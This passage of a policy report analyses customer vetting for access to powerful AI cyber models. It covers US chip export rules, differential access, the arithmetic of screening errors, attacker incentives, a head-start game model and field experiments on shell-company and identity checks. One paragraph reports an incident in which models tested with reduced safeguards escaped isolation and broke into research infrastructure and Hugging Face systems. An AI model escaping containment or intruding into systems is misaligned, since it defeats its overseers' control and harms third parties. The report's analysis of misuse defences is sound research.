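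Export controls still left a gap for chips rented outside China. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. Export controls therefore did not stop a data centre from giving a company remote use of chips that the company could not have imported, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to close the gap, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The House vote alone did not change the law, but BIS narrowed the gap in November by amending its existing regulations.

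The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. US export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't protect itself by deliberately not asking.

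The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the US government's measure of a chip's computing power. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that data centres that share work as a single system count together. An operator therefore can't stay below the limit by spreading a customer's work across linked sites. The rule also covers a data centre that starts serving such customers only after it has received the chips. Centres that already did so must obtain a licence within 90 days or risk losing future exports. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the rule.

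To comply, companies have to find out who owns their customers. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) had already advised exporters in June to trace ultimate beneficial ownership, because BIS applies its chip controls to companies based in the listed countries wherever they operate. The November rule applies according to the location of a customer's headquarters and parent companies, not whether the customer can be trusted with cyber tools. If a Chinese hospital group trains a large diagnostic model, its data centre could need a licence, while a criminal gang that rents a few chips through a US shell company would fall outside the rule.

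The rule also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including an export category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. That category would have controlled the transfer of some models, but it would not have required developers to vet people who use a model through their website or API.

### Proposals for customers who use a finished model

Proposals for this group tend to give developers guidance or general safety duties. One approach, differential access, aims to give defenders an advantage by shaping who gets which capabilities. A developer would open access to low-risk capabilities widely and encourage defenders to use them. For medium-risk capabilities, it would select defenders, apply stronger KYC and limit what each can do. It would deny the most dangerous capabilities to nearly everyone, and in the extreme case only the developer and governments would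 have them.

Supporters of differential access also want developers to consider how much society depends on an applicant and how safely the applicant could use the model, as well as whether the applicant is honest. These criteria lead to three groups of defenders. Keystone defenders are skilled and protect systems on which many others depend. Critical organisations with weak security, such as many hospitals, need help badly but may be unable to protect a powerful tool from theft. Force multipliers run less critical systems, but their work helps protect others. For each user it admits, a developer would confirm the person's identity, set what the model will do for them and monitor their use.

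An ordinary vetting programme would probably turn away a hospital with weak security. Under differential access, the hospital could instead ask a trusted operator, which keeps the model, to run a penetration test on the hospital's own portal. The operator deals directly with the system's owner, so it can confirm that the test is authorised, whereas the access programmes mostly take this on trust. But this arrangement concentrates the capability in one operator, and an independent researcher who wants to study widely used software has no system of their own to submit.

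The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests user vetting but doesn't require it. The European Commission published the code in July 2025, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the riskiest models, the code lists limiting API access to vetted users as one example of a safety measure. Signing is voluntary, and signatories may choose other measures.

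OpenAI has argued for broad access while asking governments for stronger security rules. In its cybersecurity action plan, published in April 2026, the company describes "democratizing access" to defensive tools for trusted users across society. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that the company opposed restricting such systems to a small group of approved partners. An OpenAI policy official warned that "even capable mid-tier systems" can give attackers a meaningful advantage. If so, a law that covered only the strongest models would leave attackers with useful alternatives, although it could still deny them the most capable tools.

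In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for laws requiring developers, companies that host models or build products on them, and users to secure the systems they control. It proposed that governments start with safeguards that are already agreed on and strengthen the rules as models improve.

A duty to secure systems only partly overlaps with customer vetting. Depending on its wording, the duty could make strong sign-in compulsory for users of powerful models, but it would not reveal whether an applicant had lied about their work. OpenAI based its argument partly on an incident during its own tests, in which models running with reduced safeguards escaped their isolation. They broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Customer checks could not have prevented this, because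 OpenAI was running the models itself.

### Who checks, and who answers for a mistake

The table shows how far each scheme takes over the parts of banking KYC. The last column describes the developers' present voluntary programmes.

| Part of KYC | Banks | Cloud scheme proposed in 2023 | US rule of November 2026 | Access programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Customer | Company, directors, board and key staff | Location of the customer's headquarters | Individual applicant or organisation |
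| Beneficial ownership | People with substantial control or at least 25 per cent | Same definition as in banking | Location of the ultimate parent company | Not stated |
| Risk rating | Bank's assessment, with closer checks on high-risk customers | Profiles defined by the government | Country and amount of computing power | Developer's own review, stricter for higher tiers |
| Monitoring | Account activity | Amount and broad pattern of computing | Later changes in how a data centre uses its chips | Use of the model |
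| Reporting to government | Suspicious activity | High-risk customers | Licence applications | Anthropic reviews top-tier applicants with the US government |

In each scheme, private companies do most of the checking. They already have a contract with the customer and can see at least some of what the customer does. Egan and Heim would have the cloud company keep identity records and report high-risk cases, while the Commerce Department would help design the scheme and enforce it. Under the January 2026 chip licences, BIS goes further and receives lists of some intended users before it decides whether to grant a licence.

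Liability affects how strict the checks become. Regulators can fine a bank for failing to carry out its duties, and under the November rule an exporter's liability depends on what it knew. In both systems, a company that made a serious effort to check but was deceived is in a better position than one that never checked. An AI law could likewise protect developers that followed a set procedure, or it could fine them for any attack by a customer they had admitted. The second approach would give developers a strong reason to check carefully, but also a reason to refuse anyone unusual, since they would lose almost nothing by wrongly refusing an honest researcher. Under either approach, the fines would go to the government and would not compensate victims, such as a hospital whose records an impostor had stolen.

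A right of appeal would discourage wrongful refusals. Egan and Heim want cloud companies to keep records of whom they refuse, so that they can help the government investigate and show it that they complied. These records would help a rejected customer only if the law let that customer see or challenge them. US export law allows appeals against decisions by BIS, but not against a data centre operator's decision to turn a customer away. The access programmes offer rejected applicants little beyond the chance to reapply.

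If a law on AI customer checks copied banking law in full, a researcher whose work looked suspicious might lose access without ever learning why. US law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them for suspicious activity, because a warning would help criminals escape. A legislature could reduce the problem by sending appeals to an independent body that can see the confidential evidence. The body would still need to decide how much to tell the applicant, since details can also help impostors.

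### Privacy and competition

The checks proposed for cloud customers would create large files of home addresses and identity numbers. Egan and Heim reply that companies already give this information to their banks, so it would be easy to obtain. Their reply addresses the effort of collecting the data more than the privacy risk, because each additional copy is another target for thieves.

Monitoring raises a more difficult objection, because cloud companies compete partly on privacy and some sell a form of computing that makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. Egan and Heim accept that this makes a customer's stated purpose hard to verify. They propose relying on information the cloud company already has, such as how many chips the customer rents, how long it rents them and how it connects them. This information can help distinguish training a model from running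 one without anyone reading the customer's code or data.

The same reply does not work for finished models. An authorised tester and an intruder may send a similar number of requests at similar times and pay the same bill. To tell them apart, the developer has to read their requests, and even that may not be enough. Vetting customers in advance could reduce the need to read requests later but can't eliminate it, because a thief may take over an honest customer's account. A law that required monitoring would therefore need to limit who may read the requests, why they may read them, and how long the developer may keep them. Otherwise the hospital could protect its portal only by exposing confidential test results, and perhaps patient records, to another company.

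Companies need to share information to recognise a customer whom another company has refused, but US antitrust law may restrict what competitors tell each other. Egan and Heim recommend that the government publish guidance on which exchanges the law allows. Sharing would help against someone who tries one company after another, but one wrongful refusal could then count against a researcher everywhere, which makes a right to correct the record more important.

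Critics of strict cloud rules also fear that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States. Egan and Heim respond that a high threshold would affect few customers, that the largest cloud companies can afford the checks, and that other countries should adopt the same standards. The first two points are reasonable for projects that cost tens of millions of dollars. They are much weaker for access to finished models, where the applicant may be a freelance researcher and the developer may be a small company. A law that required the same paperwork from every developer would be easiest for the largest ones to comply with.

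Developers may also have a commercial interest in whom they approve. Anthropic, for example, sells a code-scanning product and might have to vet a competitor. Published criteria and an outside appeal would make it harder to refuse a competitor for commercial reasons. OpenAI's objection to a small circle of approved partners lends some support to these measures, although OpenAI also benefits commercially when more customers qualify.

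## What a screening model predicts

Identity and company checks will pass some impostors and fail some honest applicants. Experiments have measured error rates for some of these checks, but invented round numbers make it easier to see how the errors add up and how attackers are likely to respond.

### How the errors add up

Suppose that 10,000 people apply to an access programme and that 100 of them are malicious. The developer admits 10 per cent of the malicious applicants and refuses 5 per cent of the others.

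| | Admitted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Honest | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| Total | 9,415 | 585 | 10,000 |

The harm depends on how many attackers get in and how much each of them can do. Ten groups as active as GTG-1002 would target about 300 organisations, yet the developer could truthfully report that about 99.9 per cent of its approved customers are honest. If another 90,000 honest people applied, there would still be ten attackers, but their share of approved customers would fall from about 0.1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent.

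Of the 585 people refused, 495 (about 85 per cent) are honest. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that someone is an attacker, even though the check catches nine attackers in ten.

Whether the check is worth having depends on H, the extra harm that one attacker causes with the gated model compared with the best alternative, and b, the extra harm that one defender prevents with it. The net benefit is 9,900b − 100H if the developer admits everyone, 9,405b − 10H with the check, and zero if the developer admits no one. The check beats open access if H is more than 5.5 times b, and beats a complete block if H is less than about 940 times b, so even a check with sizeable errors is better than both extremes across a wide range of assumptions.

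Whether the 495 refused defenders have lost anything depends on what they could do before. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that a developer can limit verification to requests it would otherwise refuse. Honest users who pass then gain access, and those who fail are no worse off. If the developer instead requires verification for work that was previously open, even a perfect check burdens legitimate users, because they all have to go through it.

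Wybitul also expects developers to adjust how strict the check is to balance safety against usefulness. Suppose, in the example, that a new requirement halves the false acceptance rate to 5 per cent but doubles the false rejection rate to 10 per cent. It keeps out five more attackers and 495 more defenders, or 99 defenders for each attacker, compared with 5.5 for the original check. The new requirement is therefore worthwhile only if H is more than 99 times b.

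These results depend on the guess that 100 applicants are malicious. If only ten were, the original check would stop nine attackers and refuse about 500 honest people, or about 55 for each attacker stopped. The averages also hide differences between attackers, since those who get through are probably better prepared, and so more dangerous, than those the developer refuses.

### Repeated attempts

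A refused attacker may try again. If each application independently has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of seven succeeds is 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52 per cent. If all 100 attackers applied up to seven times, about 52 would get in instead of ten.

Honest applicants also benefit from trying again. If the two decisions on each applicant were independent, a second application would cut the number shut out from 495 to about 25. But many honest applicants would be refused again for the same reason. For example, a researcher who has no document that the developer accepts will fail every time.

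The same is true of some attackers, so the figure of 52 per cent may be far too high. Suppose the developer always detects the false fronts of 90 attackers and never those of another ten. The rate of false acceptance is still 10 per cent, but only those ten attackers get in, however often the others reapply.

A developer can also make attempts less independent by keeping records of refused applicants and checking later ones for the same face, document or company. If this halved an attacker's chance after each refusal, at least one of seven attempts would succeed about 19 per cent of the time. If developers shared these records, about 85 per cent of the people in them would be honest in the example. Attackers can improve their chances by learning from each refusal. OpenAI makes this harder by not explaining failed identity checks.

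Researchers had a similar dispute about airport security. Critics of passenger profiling argued that a terrorist group could send its members on trial flights until it found one the system did not flag. *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* (Martonosi and Barnett, 2006) replied that treating the members as independent overstates the group's chances if the authorities can recognise connections between them.

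They also showed that a trial flight can discourage an attack. In their example, basic screening stops 20 per cent of attempts and extra screening stops 85 per cent. A terrorist has a 60 per cent chance of facing extra screening, and will attack only if the chance of success is at least 25 per cent. Without a trial flight, the chance of success is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.80, or 41 per cent, so the terrorist attacks. With a trial flight, a terrorist who is given extra screening learns that the chance is only 15 per cent and gives up. The overall chance of a successful attack falls to 0.4 × 0.80, or 32 per cent. The comparison with AI access is imperfect, because a successful trial flight achieves nothing in itself, whereas an impostor whose application succeeds already has the model.

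Records of refusals help only if a refused applicant cannot easily return under a new identity. Friedman and Resnick, in *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem on the internet, where people can easily replace an identity. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members, but honest newcomers must accept it too. Anthropic's one-year registration rule for small testing firms similarly delays both new front companies and honest new firms.

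### When an attacker will apply

So far, the attackers have applied regardless of cost. An economic approach to crime, which Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, helped to establish, treats offenders as people who compare the expected gain with the expected punishment. On that approach, an attacker applies if

pV − c − qL > 0

where p is the chance of admission, V is the value of the gated model over the best alternative, c is the cost of a false front, q is the chance that investigators trace the attacker, and L is what the attacker loses if they do. The table applies the rule to four attackers. All the figures are invented.

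| Attacker | p | V | c | q | L | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist within reach of the law | 5% | $20,000 | $500 | 30% | $100,000 | −$29,500 |
| Dishonest security professional within reach of the law | 30% | $200,000 | $5,000 | 30% | $500,000 | −$95,000 |
| Well-funded gang beyond its reach | 10% | $1 million | $20,000 | 30% | $50,000 | +$65,000 |
| State group | 30% | $5 million | $200,000 | 30% | $100,000 | +$1.27 million |

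The opportunist stays away because the expected loss from being traced, $30,000, would exceed the $20,000 the model is worth, even if admission were certain. An identity check can therefore deter people it would have failed to catch. Wybitul sees the main use of cheap identity checks, which cost less than $2 per user, as leaving a record for investigators and discouraging misuse. The decision is closer for the dishonest professional. Applying would be worth $45,000 if admission were certain, so the chance of refusal matters.

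The gang and the state group face the same chance of being traced but have much less to lose. If no one will arrest them, L may be little more than the loss of the account and the false front. To deter the gang by refusals alone, the developer would have to reduce p from 10 per cent to below 3.5 per cent. A borrowed identity weakens deterrence further by lowering q, because the record leads first to the person who lent the passport.

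The rule also predicts how long an attacker will persist. If applications are independent, a refusal doesn't change the expected gain from the next one, so a gang that found the first application worthwhile will keep applying until it gets in. If the developer's records halve p after each refusal, the gang's expected gain falls to $15,000 on the second application and becomes a loss of $10,000 on the third, so it stops after two. Its overall chance of admission is then about 14.5 per cent, rather than close to certain.

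Because of this threshold, a small improvement in screening can have a disproportionate effect. Martonosi and Barnett give an example in which the lowest chance of success that terrorists will accept is spread evenly between 25 and 75 per cent. Raising the chance of stopping an attempt from 35 to 40 per cent cuts the overall chance of a successful attack from 52 to 42 per cent. Half of that improvement comes from people who no longer try.

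The cost of a front company is easy to overestimate. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) study systems that require a resource, such as a verified phone number, for each account. If one number supports several accounts, an attacker pays for it only once. Using prices from 2013 and 2014, and assuming five accounts per SIM card, they found that counting the price of a separate number for each account overstated the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. An attacker could similarly spread the cost of a front company by using it to apply to several developers or to get a whole team approved at once.

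Raising the price is often a poor remedy. In one case that Maleki and colleagues work through, honest users buy single verification codes while attackers share SIM cards, so making the codes more expensive raises costs only for the honest users. A limit of three accounts per number removes the attackers' saving without raising the price for someone who needs one account, though it inconveniences people with good reasons to have several. OpenAI's 90-day limit on reusing an identity document is a cap of this kind. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that splitting work between accounts is also harder after admission, because switching accounts takes effort and can create unusual patterns that a provider can detect.

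*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much time, rather than money, an attacker needs. It proposes that a developer pay testers to find out how long it takes to get round the safeguards. A separate team would estimate how long a banned user takes to regain access when identity checks are in place, and experts would assess the illegal methods that the team could not try. The developer would then compare the total time with how long attackers are willing to persist. The argument covers only novices acting alone with less than $30,000, so it does not apply to states or well-funded gangs.

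### When the lead shrinks

V falls as other models catch up with the gated one. In the example, the gang stops applying once V drops below $350,000. The developer would then see fewer impostors and might credit its check, when in fact the attackers had found a good enough model elsewhere.

A smaller lead also weakens the case for having a gate. Suppose a defender can use the gated model to prevent one unit of harm, and an attacker can do 20 units. Compared with open access, the check prevents 90 × 20 = 1,800 units of harm and gives up 495 through wrongful refusals, for a net gain of 1,305. Suppose also that applying places a burden of 0.05 units on each of the 9,900 honest applicants in time, money and privacy, or another 495 in total. At first the gate is clearly worthwhile. But as the lead shrinks, so does the gain of 1,305, while the burden of applying stays the same. Once the lead is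 below about 38 per cent of its original size, the gate does more harm than good.

That calculation assumes that attackers and defenders have equally good alternatives. A criminal can switch to an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, but a hospital may forbid its staff to use one. In that case, the gate loses its value against attackers sooner, while much of the harm to wrongly refused defenders remains.

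### The Oracle's Gambit

Even a temporary lead may be useful if defenders can exploit it first. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, use game theory to ask how long defenders should have a new AI model before attackers do. Their game has three players: a developer, a defender and an adversary. The developer moves first and commits to one of three policies:

- **Public release:** both sides get the new model at once.
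- **Pre-release:** the defender gets it immediately, and the adversary has to wait a fixed number of rounds, each lasting a week.
- **Embargo:** neither side gets it, and both continue with the previous model.

The defender and the adversary then race over the same few software flaws. The adversary has to find a flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and release a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. Once the patch is out, the adversary can also study it to find the flaw it fixes. Each side's weekly chance of completing a step depends on which AI model it has.

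Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five kinds of security expert and estimate these chances from benchmark results, so the figures are not direct measurements. From Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the estimated weekly chance of writing a working exploit rose from 14 to 26 per cent, and the chance of writing a patch rose from 24 to 31 per cent.

The average wait for a step, in weeks, is one divided by its weekly chance. With Mythos Preview on both sides, the adversary needs about 7 weeks on average to produce an exploit, and the defender needs about 10 to release a patch. An adversary with only Opus 4.6 needs nearly 12 weeks, which puts the defender ahead on average. But when both sides used the same model and it improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the defender's losses hardly changed and attacks became more frequent.

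The developer's payoff is the defender's result minus a penalty for each week of delay. Landolt and colleagues set that penalty at 0.05, where 1 is the damage from a week of attacks on an unpatched flaw. With two flaws, the best policy for Mythos Preview was a 24-week pre-release. Compared with public release, it improved the defender's result by 3.48 and reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27.

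They then varied the estimated chances at random in a version with one flaw. Pre-release remained the best policy in 80 to 95 per cent of trials, depending on which two AI models they compared. The average gain was smaller when the new model was only slightly better, at 1.31 for the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, compared with 2.17 for the step to Mythos Preview. This fits the argument that a smaller lead weakens the case for restricting access.

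It is much more certain that defenders should get a head start than how long it should last. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on the losses from delay. When they modelled one flaw instead of two, the best window was about 12 weeks. They also assume that the defender can see exactly how far the adversary has got, which no real defender can. Most importantly for customer vetting, they assume that the adversary cannot use the new model at all until the window ends.

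### If attackers get in during the head start

Landolt and colleagues do not test that assumption, but their published figures allow a rough check. A 24-week delay reduces the developer's gain by 24 × 0.05 = 1.2, so the net gain from pre-release is 3.48 − 1.2 = 2.28. If the adversary gets in at the start, both sides have the new model, as they would under public release. The developer then loses the gain of 3.48 as well as the 1.2 lost to delay. If the probability of such a breach is x, the expected net gain is 3.48(1 − x) − 1.2.

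The expected gain remains positive as long as x is below about 66 per cent. At the 10 per cent chance from the earlier example, it is 1.93. At 52 per cent, the chance that at least one of seven independent attempts succeeds, it is 0.46. A defender who did not know about the breach might do worse than this. But an adversary who takes 12 weeks to get in gives the defender a 12-week head start, so a check that only delays attackers still has some value.

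The result is much less robust if there are many attackers and one breach is enough to spoil the head start for everyone. That could happen if the first attacker to get in sold exploits or access to the rest. With ten attackers who each have a 10 per cent chance of getting in, the probability of at least one breach is already 65 per cent, about the level at which pre-release stops being worthwhile. With 100 attackers, a breach is almost certain. If each attacker instead does only their own share of the damage, admitting ten out of 100 removes about a tenth of the benefit. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because a group has limited time and staff but can pass on what it finds. Preventing resale and detecting misuse after admission could therefore matter as much to the head start as the original check.

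The game also has a single defender, who always gets access. In practice, some defenders fail the check and many never apply. If those admitted can protect only some of the systems at risk, the benefit shrinks roughly in proportion. With a 10 per cent chance of a breach, they would have to protect systems that account for about 38 per cent of the potential damage for a 24-week pre-release to beat public release. A few large software makers might manage that if most of the danger lies in widely shared programs. Opening applications to more defenders would protect more systems, but would also give more attackers a chance to apply.

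## Experiments that tested identity and company checks

Researchers in other fields have measured real error rates for identity and company checks, unlike the invented rates in the screening example. Some asked thousands of firms for anonymous companies and bank accounts, and others tested software that compares identity documents with faces. The results apply only partly to AI access programmes, because company sellers, banks and AI developers check their customers for different reasons.

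### Global Shell Games

In 2010 and 2011, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how hard it is to obtain a company that nobody can trace to its owner. They sent 7,466 email requests to 3,773 corporate service providers in 182 countries, as they describe in *Global Shell Games*. These providers set up companies for clients, file the paperwork and pay the government fee. Financial Action Task Force standards require that the authorities be able to find out who really controls a company. At the time, the authorities relied mostly on the providers for this information, because company registers rarely recorded beneficial owners.

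The researchers invented 21 consultants, who said they wanted a company to limit their liability, reduce their taxes and keep their business confidential. Each email asked what the company would cost and which identity documents the provider needed. If a provider did not answer within about a week, the researchers wrote again. If a provider answered without saying which documents it needed, they asked directly. They did not buy any companies, because signing legal papers in a false name would have been a crime.

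A provider met the standard if it asked for a certified or notarised copy of a government photo ID. In 48 per cent of replies, the provider did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent it asked for no identity documents. Providers in tax havens did much better than those in developed countries. On average, a customer would have had to approach about 25 providers in tax havens before one offered a company without any identification, compared with 12 in developing countries and eight in developed ones. In a separate US sample, only ten of the 1,722 providers asked for notarised documents. Providers in several countries that regulate them had near-perfect records, so the check is feasible where a government requires it.

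The researchers randomly assigned customer profiles to providers, which let them measure how providers responded to risk. The low-risk profiles were consultants from countries such as Sweden and New Zealand. The corruption profile was a consultant on government procurement from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan. The terrorism profile was a citizen of a country such as Yemen or Lebanon who said he worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. The table shows the results as percentages of all approaches, excluding the separate US sample.

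| Customer profile | Approaches | No reply | Refusal | Certified ID required | Weaker ID required | No ID required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,118 | 44.9 | 11.1 | 18.9 | 16.5 | 8.7 |
| Corruption | 429 | 53.6 | 8.4 | 15.2 | 14.0 | 8.9 |
| Terrorism | 425 | 58.1 | 10.1 | 15.3 | 11.1 | 5.4 |

A customer's apparent risk had more effect on whether providers replied than on how carefully they checked. About a third of those that replied asked for certified identification, whichever profile they were dealing with (34 per cent for low-risk, 33 per cent for corruption and 37 per cent for terrorism). The rules require providers to examine riskier customers more closely, but there is little sign in these figures that they did. The terrorism profile still made an untraceable company harder to get, because fewer providers offered one, while the corruption profile made almost no difference.

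Telling providers about the international standard did not make them more likely to follow it. In the US sample, an email that mentioned enforcement by the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, reduced offers without identification from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent of approaches. Outside the US sample, demands for certified identification fell from 18.9 to 14.2 per cent when the customer offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

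The researchers checked whether firms had stayed silent as a way of refusing a suspicious customer. They sent a harmless message to the firms that had never replied, asking whether they were still in business. More than 90 per cent ignored that too, so most of the silence probably had nothing to do with risk.

The experiment measured whether firms ask for identification, not whether they would notice a forged passport. Anthropic and OpenAI do ask individual applicants for identification, so they avoid the study's most basic failure, which was not asking at all. But an AI developer that accepts a company registration also relies on the firm that set up the company. If that firm never asked for a passport, it may be impossible to trace a genuine registration number to a person. The same problem could arise under any law that leaves the checking to intermediaries, as the US draft rule of 2024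 would have done with foreign resellers of cloud computing.

### The second round and the banks

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade in which many governments had tightened their rules. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) compare the two rounds in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*. Providers offered a company without identification in 10 per cent of about 5,400 approaches, up from 8.7 per cent. Among providers willing to sell a company, the share that did not insist on certified identification rose from about 66 to 77 per cent.

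That may not mean that providers became less careful, because the second search was more thorough and found different firms, and some of the original firms had closed. Findley and colleagues therefore treat the apparent decline as tentative, but they found no sign of improvement. They also compared the first-round results with a score for each jurisdiction's laws on financial secrecy and money laundering. Providers in places with stricter laws complied more often, but the score accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation. A new duty to check AI customers could likewise change developers' written policies more than it changes how their reviewers work.

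A related experiment tested banks, which face much heavier penalties than company sellers. The researchers formed real shell companies with different risk profiles and asked banks around the world for corporate accounts (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024, *Banking bad?*). They registered the companies in places including the British Virgin Islands, Papua New Guinea, Delaware and New Zealand, and sent more than 15,000 emails to about 5,000 banks. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), a draft of the study, reports that the emails contained no false information and that about 23 per cent received a reply.

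The banks responded only slightly to risk. In the abstract for *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman call the banks "moderately responsive to risk" and describe the effects as small. The banks did not respond to reward either, and treated a company with $30 million in revenue much like one with $500,000. Before the experiment, the researchers had asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict the results, and the scholars expected banks to be far more sensitive to risk than they were.

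When banks did react to an obvious danger, such as a link to Pakistan or an owner who insisted on secrecy, they tended to refuse the customer rather than investigate further. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) adds that about a third of the replies asking for identification did not specify that it had to be the beneficial owner's, so a company could have satisfied those banks with an employee's passport.

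The researchers attribute this to the standard procedures that large organisations use to handle applications, which leave staff little room to judge how risky each customer is. Anthropic's tiers avoid part of this problem because they require more evidence for more powerful access, which a reviewer can apply as a checklist. Reviewers would still need the kind of judgement that the banks rarely exercised to decide that one testing firm looks more suspicious than another with the same credentials.

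The bank study resembles an access programme more closely than Global Shell Games does, since a bank decides for itself whether to take on a customer and can be harmed by a bad decision. But the researchers recorded only what banks said they would require, so a bank might have found the problem later, when it examined the documents. Neither the fictitious consultants nor the real companies had to show a professional record, whereas a firm that wants Anthropic's Red Team Access must provide credentials or evidence of client work.

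### What company registers now record

When the second round ended, official ownership registers were a weak remedy because many accepted companies' declarations of their owners without proof. Findley and colleagues point out that the UK register listed a beneficial owner called "Mr Jesus Christ" whose country of residence was "Heaven". The UK has since started to verify the people behind its companies. The United States has stopped collecting most ownership information.

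The UK rule took effect on 18 November 2025. A new company cannot register until its directors have verified their identity, and anyone with significant control must do so within 14 days. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that about 90 per cent of live companies had complied after a year. The process also led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data. Companies House has begun to penalise non-compliant companies and plans to mark missing verifications on the public register. An AI developer could then see there whether a UK applicant had missed its deadline.

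Verification makes it much harder to register an invented director, but it does not show whether a real director is taking orders from someone else. People can also verify their identity through an authorised corporate service provider, the kind of firm that Global Shell Games tested. In those cases, the reliability of the check depends partly on how well the authorities supervise the providers.

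The US exemption of domestic companies from beneficial ownership reporting became permanent in August 2026. The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced that FinCEN would also delete the information US persons had already filed. Foreign companies registered to do business there must still report their foreign owners. A developer therefore learns less about who controls an applicant from a US registration number than from a British one.

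The European Union has stricter rules but limits who can see its ownership registers. Its highest court ruled in November 2022 that opening them to everyone violated the rights to privacy and data protection. Transparency International EU's *European Union’s regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) describes the law that followed in 2024. Companies must report changes of ownership within 28 days and check their information at least once a year. Banks and other businesses covered by money-laundering rules must consult the register and also verify owners from reliable sources. A bank that concludes an entry is wrong must ask the customer to correct it.

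Outsiders who want to use an EU beneficial ownership register must show a legitimate interest in fighting money laundering, the crimes behind it or terrorist financing. A developer that wanted to screen out hackers would have to justify its request on those grounds, and might still be unable to use the register. Kyckr's *Beneficial Ownership Registers in the EU* reports that the company's staff tried to use all 27 national registers from Britain, mostly in July and August 2026. It concluded that only 12 were usable from outside the EU, and many of the others required an EU electronic identity. Kyckr sells access to company registers, so it benefits from showing that they are hard to use, but it describes the obstacle it met in each country.

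### Documents, faces and live persons

Remote identity proofing usually has three steps. Software examines a photograph of an identity document, compares the portrait on it with a selfie, and checks that the selfie shows a live person rather than a picture or a mask. The US Department of Homeland Security has tested each step separately at a facility in Maryland, most recently in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. AI developers rely on the same general type of product, so these tests are more directly relevant than the experiments with companies.

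Document checks did worst. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that the US Department of Homeland Security tested seven systems on documents from Maryland and California and on fraudulent ones. One system met the target for false acceptance and another the target for false rejection, but none met both.

Face matching gave better results, though they varied widely between systems. The department tested 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers who used ordinary smartphones, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten systems met all the minimum thresholds and five of those also met stricter goals. Some of the other six failed early, when the software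 had to find the portrait on the document and crop it correctly, so an honest applicant with a genuine document and a matching face could fail the check.

For live-person detection, the department tested six active systems, which ask the user to do something such as turn their head, and 12 passive ones, which do not. The best system, from the company Identy.io, blocked every attempted deception, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. A developer can't assume that its own supplier would do as well. The department does not name suppliers in its results, and those that do badly have little reason to identify themselves. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* noted that this anonymity also made an earlier series of tests harder to interpret.

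These figures matter especially for Anthropic's lowest tier, where the company does not always require a live selfie. Without one, a forger has to pass only the document check, which was the weakest of the three steps in the 2025 tests. Adding the other steps makes impersonation harder but also gives honest applicants more ways to fail. If each of three steps wrongly rejected 5 per cent of honest applicants, and the errors were independent, about 14 per cent would fail at least one.

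Evidence on differences between demographic groups is encouraging but limited. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* reports that in an earlier round of face-matching tests, the more effective systems performed consistently across demographic groups and types of smartphone. This doesn't show whether the weaker systems were also consistent. For live-person detection, Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* repeats a supplier's announcement that its product caught every deception in every gender, race and skin-tone group. That result doesn't show whether the product accepted real users equally well across groups, and the same article says that wrongful rejections of real users still needed to be reduced across the systems tested.

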